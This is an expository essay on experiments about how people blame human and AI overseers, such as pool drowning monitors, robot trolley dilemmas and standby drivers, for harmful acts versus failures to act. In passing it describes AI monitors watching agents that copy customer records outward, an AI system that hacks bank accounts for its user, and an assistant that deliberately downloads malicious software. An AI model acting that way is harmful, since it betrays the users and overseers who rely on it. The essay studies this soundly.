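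Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to set the doses that pumps deliver to patients. The system reads a patient's weight in pounds as kilograms and sets more than twice the correct dose. Amira, the pharmacist assigned to oversee the pumps, opens the patient's chart and makes the same mistake. In one version, the pump starts only when she presses "approve", and she presses it. In the other, the pump starts after a minute unless she presses "stop", and she doesn't. Either way, the patient is very sick for a week.

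Other readers would judge Daniel, a pharmacist whom nobody has asked to oversee anything. He is logged in for another task, happens to open the same chart, has the same buttons and makes the same mistake. If people judge overseers as they judge other protectors, the difference in blame between approving the dose and failing to stop it should be smaller for Amira than for Daniel. Each reader should see only one version and rate the pharmacist, the hospital and the company that made the system separately, so that blaming one more doesn't automatically mean blaming another less.

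The system makes the same error every time, which avoids the problem in the stories about cars with two drivers. Pressing "approve" and doing nothing also leave the same evidence, provided the story says that the hospital's records show who opened the chart. Without that detail, pressing "approve" would leave a trace but doing nothing might not, and readers might be reacting to how easy the failure is to prove.

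The result would matter to hospitals because concern about blame could influence their choice of oversight system in ways that have little to do with which one catches more errors. If people blame Amira much more for approving the dose than for letting it through, overseers who worry about blame will prefer systems that act unless someone stops them, even where these are more dangerous. Managers, by contrast, may prefer an approval button because each click records that a particular employee accepted the decision.

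Another set of versions could replace the AI system with a trainee who makes the same mistake about the patient's weight. This would show whether people treat overseeing a machine differently from supervising a person. But even if Daniel's gap were as big as the one in the repeated tennis story, an experimenter would need about 2,500 readers to have a good chance of detecting that Amira's role removes the gap when she supervises a trainee but not when she oversees an AI system. Pressing "approve" may also strike people as much milder than recommending a dressing that will make somebody ill. Daniel's gap would then be small, and the experiment would need even more readers.

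## AI systems assigned to watch for harm

Suppose Ruth's pool responds to the accident by buying a drowning detection system. Its software follows each swimmer on camera and alerts the lifeguard through a wristband if one seems to be in trouble. A few weeks later another child sinks, the system sends no alert, and the child spends a week in hospital.

The pool's system is an AI monitor, an AI system assigned to detect harm or misconduct and to raise an alarm or intervene. Some AI monitors watch other AI systems. A company might let an AI agent work through its customer accounts while a separate system reads every command the agent issues. If the agent starts copying customer records to an outside address, the monitor should alert an employee or block the command.

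An AI system that watches a swimming pool for people lying on the bottom can have most of the features of a designated protector. Everyone at the pool can know that the system has the job, which harm it should detect and whom it should protect, and the system has the power to raise an alarm. But it hasn't accepted the job, and it's hard to see what accepting would mean for such software. People might therefore judge it like a lifeguard who failed, or like a smoke alarm with a flat battery. They may say that a family died because the smoke alarm didn't go off, but they don't blame the alarm.

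### Robots and the runaway train

Most experiments on machines that fail to act pose a moral dilemma instead of describing a machine assigned to watch for harm. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported two online experiments in which 316 people judged a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save several. People blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing. They expected the robot to make the sacrifice, and blamed it more than the human if it didn't.

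Malle and Scheutz followed this up with three larger experiments in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* In the main story, a repairman, a repair robot or an AI system is checking the rail controls in a coal mine when a train carrying four miners loses its brakes. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless it is switched to a side rail, where it will kill one miner working there. Readers learned whether the train was switched, then rated blame on a slider from none to the most possible.

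The table gives the act-omission gap for the human and for a robot that looked like a machine.

| Version | Gap for the human | Gap for the robot | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with pictures | 20.1 | −7.4 | Reversed |
| Experiment 2, with pictures | 18.1 | 13.4 | Smaller |
| Experiment 3, text only | 30.7 | 0 | Absent |
| Experiment 3, with a picture | 17.7 | −5.1 | Reversed |

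The robot's gap was below the human's every time, but the evidence for a true reversal is weak. The researchers' tests compare the robot's gap with the human's, so they don't show that the robot's gap is below zero. In the second and largest experiment, with 941 people, the two gaps did not differ significantly, and Malle and Scheutz call it a failure to replicate. The difference also disappeared in the first experiment when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner", which drew attention to the victim.

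The robot's appearance also affected blame. When the picture showed a humanoid robot, people blamed it in roughly the same pattern as the human, although the text was identical. They judged the AI system like the human too, blaming it more for switching the train than for leaving it alone. That system noticed the train through surveillance cameras, so it is the agent most like the one at Ruth's pool. Malle and Scheutz suspected that most people had no mental picture of "an AI" and fell back on their general view of what was right. The experiments are about ten years old, and people who now talk to chatbots every day may have a clearer idea of what an AI is.

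Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) later drew a broader claim from these results. In *The AI Double Standard*, they write that people have blamed AI systems more than humans for failing to intervene in dilemmas where they could have saved lives. They cite one study for this, *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* by Takanori Komatsu, Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz (2021), which used the same kind of dilemma in the United States and Japan and found similar judgments in both. Manoli and colleagues' own experiments concern an assistant that deliberately downloads malicious software, rather than one that fails to intervene.

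None of these dilemma experiments tested an assigned duty. The robot in the mine was there to check the rail controls, not to protect the miners, and the researchers didn't compare it with a robot that had that job. The number of deaths also differs, because acting kills one miner and doing nothing lets four die. People who blame the robot for doing nothing may simply expect a machine to choose the smaller number of deaths. The system at the pool doesn't have to hurt anyone to save the child, and if it sounds a false alarm, a lifeguard enters the water unnecessarily.

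### The standby driver

Awad and colleagues came closer to testing how people judge an AI monitor. They described crashes in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian, and told participants that the second driver's job was to monitor the first and intervene if the first made an error. Some real cars work this way, with a person driving and software ready to take over in an emergency.

When the main driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian and the standby machine did nothing, participants gave the standby machine an average of 53.4 out of 100 if the main driver was a person, and 68 if the main driver was another machine. So a machine seems to be judged less harshly for failing to correct a person than for failing to correct another machine.

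Awad and colleagues' statistical model also allows a rough comparison of acts and omissions. Averaged over the different types of car in their first study, it implies these ratings for the second driver:

| Second driver | Wrongly takes over and hits the pedestrian | Fails to take over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 85 | 76 | 9 |
| Machine | 83 | 59 | 24 |

If these figures are right, participants condemned a machine about as much as a person for a fatal intervention, but much less than a person for standing by. That is the opposite of the pattern in the mine scenario. It would also mean that people judge an AI monitor more leniently than a human monitor for failing to act.

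There are several reasons for caution. Only the driver who fails to take over has a main driver to share the blame with, and participants may find it easier to shift blame from a machine to somebody else. The figures also combine ratings of blame and causal responsibility, and ratings of the car and the company behind it. When both drivers failed, the person's rating was less than 3 points higher than the machine's in the researchers' largest study, which had 2,000 participants, compared with about 17 points higher in the first study.

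In all of these stories, the second driver's job was to monitor. To find out whether the job itself changes the gap, the researchers would have needed to include a machine that could have taken over but had no such job, such as a parking assistant that happened to be switched on.

### People who refuse to blame a machine

In Malle and Scheutz's three experiments, between 23% and 36% of participants explicitly rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent. Among people who saw pictures in the third experiment, 45% rejected blaming the AI system and 26% rejected blaming the robots. Many said that the programmers were responsible or that a machine has no moral capacities.

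*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies in which 1,153 people judged AI systems whose decisions had harmed someone, along with the systems' developers and users. Participants who thought a machine was a suitable target gave it as much blame as the humans, and the others didn't blame it at all. Participants blamed the humans more when the decision was unfair or very harmful, but this hardly affected how much they blamed the machine.

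Some readers think a machine cannot deserve blame, and including them in an average can distort the measured gap between blame for acts and blame for omissions. Suppose that 70% of readers would give 60 points of blame to a drowning alarm that stayed silent, and 80 to one that wrongly told the lifeguard the pool was clear. The other 30% would give zero in both cases. The averages are then 42 and 56, a gap of 14 points, even though the gap is 20 points among readers who blame the machine. A researcher who looked only at the averages might conclude that people care less about the difference between acts and omissions when they judge machines. It would be better to ask readers whether the machine can deserve blame, and to report the two groups separately.

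People's willingness to blame a machine may also depend on the setting. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) found in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* that participants in a laboratory were unwilling to blame or punish a robot, whereas people online were more willing to punish one. Most of the evidence on machines comes from people reading short stories online, so it may overstate how much people would blame a real pool alarm.

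Wrongness may not follow the same pattern as blame. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people about a farm manager who uses a fertiliser that can pollute the groundwater. The manager was described as an employee, a company or a robot, and people rated the conduct about equally wrong in all three cases. But according to Manoli and colleagues' summary, they blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill. Someone could think it was wrong for the drowning system to stay silent and still not blame it.

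Philosophers disagree about whether blaming machines is a mistake. *Robots to Blame?* argues that blaming a robot doesn't meet the rational conditions for blame and is also morally wrong in itself. According to Lima and colleagues, others see blame as a social practice that doesn't depend on its target having feelings or moral understanding. On this view, blaming a monitor could be reasonable if it served some purpose, though blaming whoever can fix the monitor would probably serve the pool's swimmers better.

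### Which explanations could apply to a machine

Of the explanations for why a duty raises blame for Ruth's inaction, causation carries over most easily to AI systems. People saw Bob's failure to water the plants as a cause because he had broken a promise. A silent alarm breaks no promise, but it fails to do its one job, which probably makes it stand out from everything else that didn't rescue the child. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, offers some support. In stories about driving, medicine and the military, people blamed agents who violated a norm more than agents who followed it, and the difference was the same for humans and machines. But people can call something a cause without blaming it, as they did with the smoke alarm with a flat battery. Being assigned to watch for harm might raise an AI system's causal rating and leave its blame rating close to zero, so it is worth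 asking about both.

Normality could also affect how people judge machines. Alarms normally go off, so when one fails, it is easy to imagine that it had gone off. If so, people should react more strongly to a failure by a system that had never missed a swimmer than to one by a system that misses a third of them, even if both have the same job.

A machine's omission may be easier to prove than a person's. The pool's software could record that it had tracked the child to the bottom, estimated a 30% chance that he was in trouble, and sent no alarm. There is no such record of Ruth's attention. If people are lenient about omissions because omissions usually leave no evidence, they should be less lenient about this one. But the pool or the manufacturer owns the record, and the child's parents may never see it.

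The explanation based directly on obligation is harder to apply to machines, because an obligation needs somebody who can owe it, and people may not think of machines in this way. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) compared judgments of human and artificial agents in a dilemma about a lethal military strike. They found that people less readily saw the artificial agents as part of a social structure, and so justified those agents' decisions differently. A role is a place in a social structure, so giving a machine a role may affect people's judgments less than giving one to a person.

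Lima and colleagues also describe an earlier study of bail decisions in which people gave AI systems fewer responsibilities for the future than they gave human decision-makers, but blamed both about equally when things went wrong. If people blame machines that they don't think have duties, giving a machine a duty may add little to that blame.

Judgments of character also seem to require a person, since people can't infer from a silent alarm whether it cares about swimmers. But people do draw conclusions from how an AI system behaves. In Manoli and colleagues' experiments, participants who read about the AI assistant that downloaded malicious software thought worse of it and of AI systems in general. When the assistant was human, they thought worse of that person and of other assistants, but not of all humans. So if the drowning-detection system misses a child, people may trust other monitors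 less, including those made by other companies. That would be a judgment more about reliability than about character, but it could matter more to the companies than blame does.

An experimenter could test how much of the role effect carries over to machines by varying why a pool installed its cameras. In one version, the pool installed the system to detect drowning. In the other, it installed the same system to count swimmers so that the café knows how many lunches to make. In both versions, the software can message the lifeguard, and while a child lies on the bottom, it either sends her a message that the pool is clear or sends nothing. If the assigned job matters for machines, readers should judge the false message and the silence more alike when the system was installed to detect drowning. Other readers could judge a lifeguard and a café worker who give the same message or say nothing,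 to show whether the job matters as much for a machine as for a person.

### The people behind the monitor

People who won't blame the alarm may still want to blame someone. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people to investigate a crash between a car and a taxi that was either self-driving or driven by a person. Once participants had all the evidence, they blamed the self-driving car and the human driver about equally. But they gave the taxi company 68.4 out of 100 points of blame when the taxi drove itself and 34.8 when a person was driving. They rated each party separately, so they could blame the company more without blaming anyone else less. A pool operator that replaces a lifeguard with a detection system might therefore receive about twice as much blame for an accident as it would have with the lifeguard.

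In the same study, participants gave less blame to a driver or car that had made an effort to prevent the crash. Stojilović and colleagues left obligation out of their model, so they can't say whether effort matters more when preventing the harm is the agent's job. But a drowning alarm that sounds too late would probably anger people less than one that never sounds.

Developers also receive a lot of blame, even when they are far from the harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) described an AI system that makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. In one version, the developer ran safety tests, learned that the system could attack banks and released it anyway. In another, the developer never ran the tests. Participants judged the two developers similarly on causation and blame.

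This is one of the few results that come close to comparing a deliberate wrong with an omission by someone who had a duty to prevent harm, and it fits the idea that a role shrinks the gap in how people judge the two. But both developers released the system, so even the one who skipped the tests had acted. The user's instructions also differed. He told the system to hack the banks in the version with the skipped tests, but only to make money in the other.

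If the maker of the drowning-detection system never tested it on small children, people will probably blame the maker about as much as if it had run the test, seen the system fail and sold it anyway. They might blame the maker even more if the system misses swimmers with dark skin, since Lima and colleagues found that unfairness was the main influence on how much people blamed developers.

A system's failure to act can result from something its manager did. Suppose the manufacturer set the alarm to sound when the software estimates a 20% chance of drowning, but the manager raised the setting to 40% because the alarm kept going off for children who were holding their breath for fun. The child on the bottom scored 30%, so the alarm didn't sound because she had changed the setting. If the manufacturer had set the alarm at 40% and she had left it there, she would have made the same mistake by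 omission. The two versions match closely, and she has the same duty to the swimmers in both, so this would be a better test of the act-omission gap for protectors than most of the existing stories.

Ruth is also still on shift. Perhaps she stopped scanning the water because she expected the band to buzz, just as other people stand down once they know someone has the job. People probably won't have much sympathy for her. Awad and colleagues attribute the difference between their human and machine drivers to people blaming the machine less when it shares control with a person. Carro and Lagnado found that adding a developer to the story lowered blame for the user but not for the AI system, most clearly when the user had given a harmless instruction. So having another party to blame may help people whose own part was innocent much more than it helps a lifeguard who wasn't watching.

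Victims may also get some of the blame. In the taxi study, participants gave the injured driver 26.3 points of blame after a crash with a self-driving car and 20.9 after a crash with a human driver. The difference is small, and the injured driver had not relied on the car to protect him. A mother who went for coffee because a sign at the pool advertised the new system has a better excuse, although some people will think she should not have trusted a machine.

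When an AI monitor fails to stop another AI system, people can also blame the system that did the harm. Carro and Lagnado tried describing the hacking system as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had given a harmless instruction, participants blamed the tool more than the planner (79 points against 70). They gave the user 28 points, compared with 50 when the story described a single system. A company that adds a monitor to its AI agent might likewise reduce the blame on the employee who set the task, whether or not the monitor works. But the planner in this story helped commit the theft, and people may react differently to a component that only failed to stop it.
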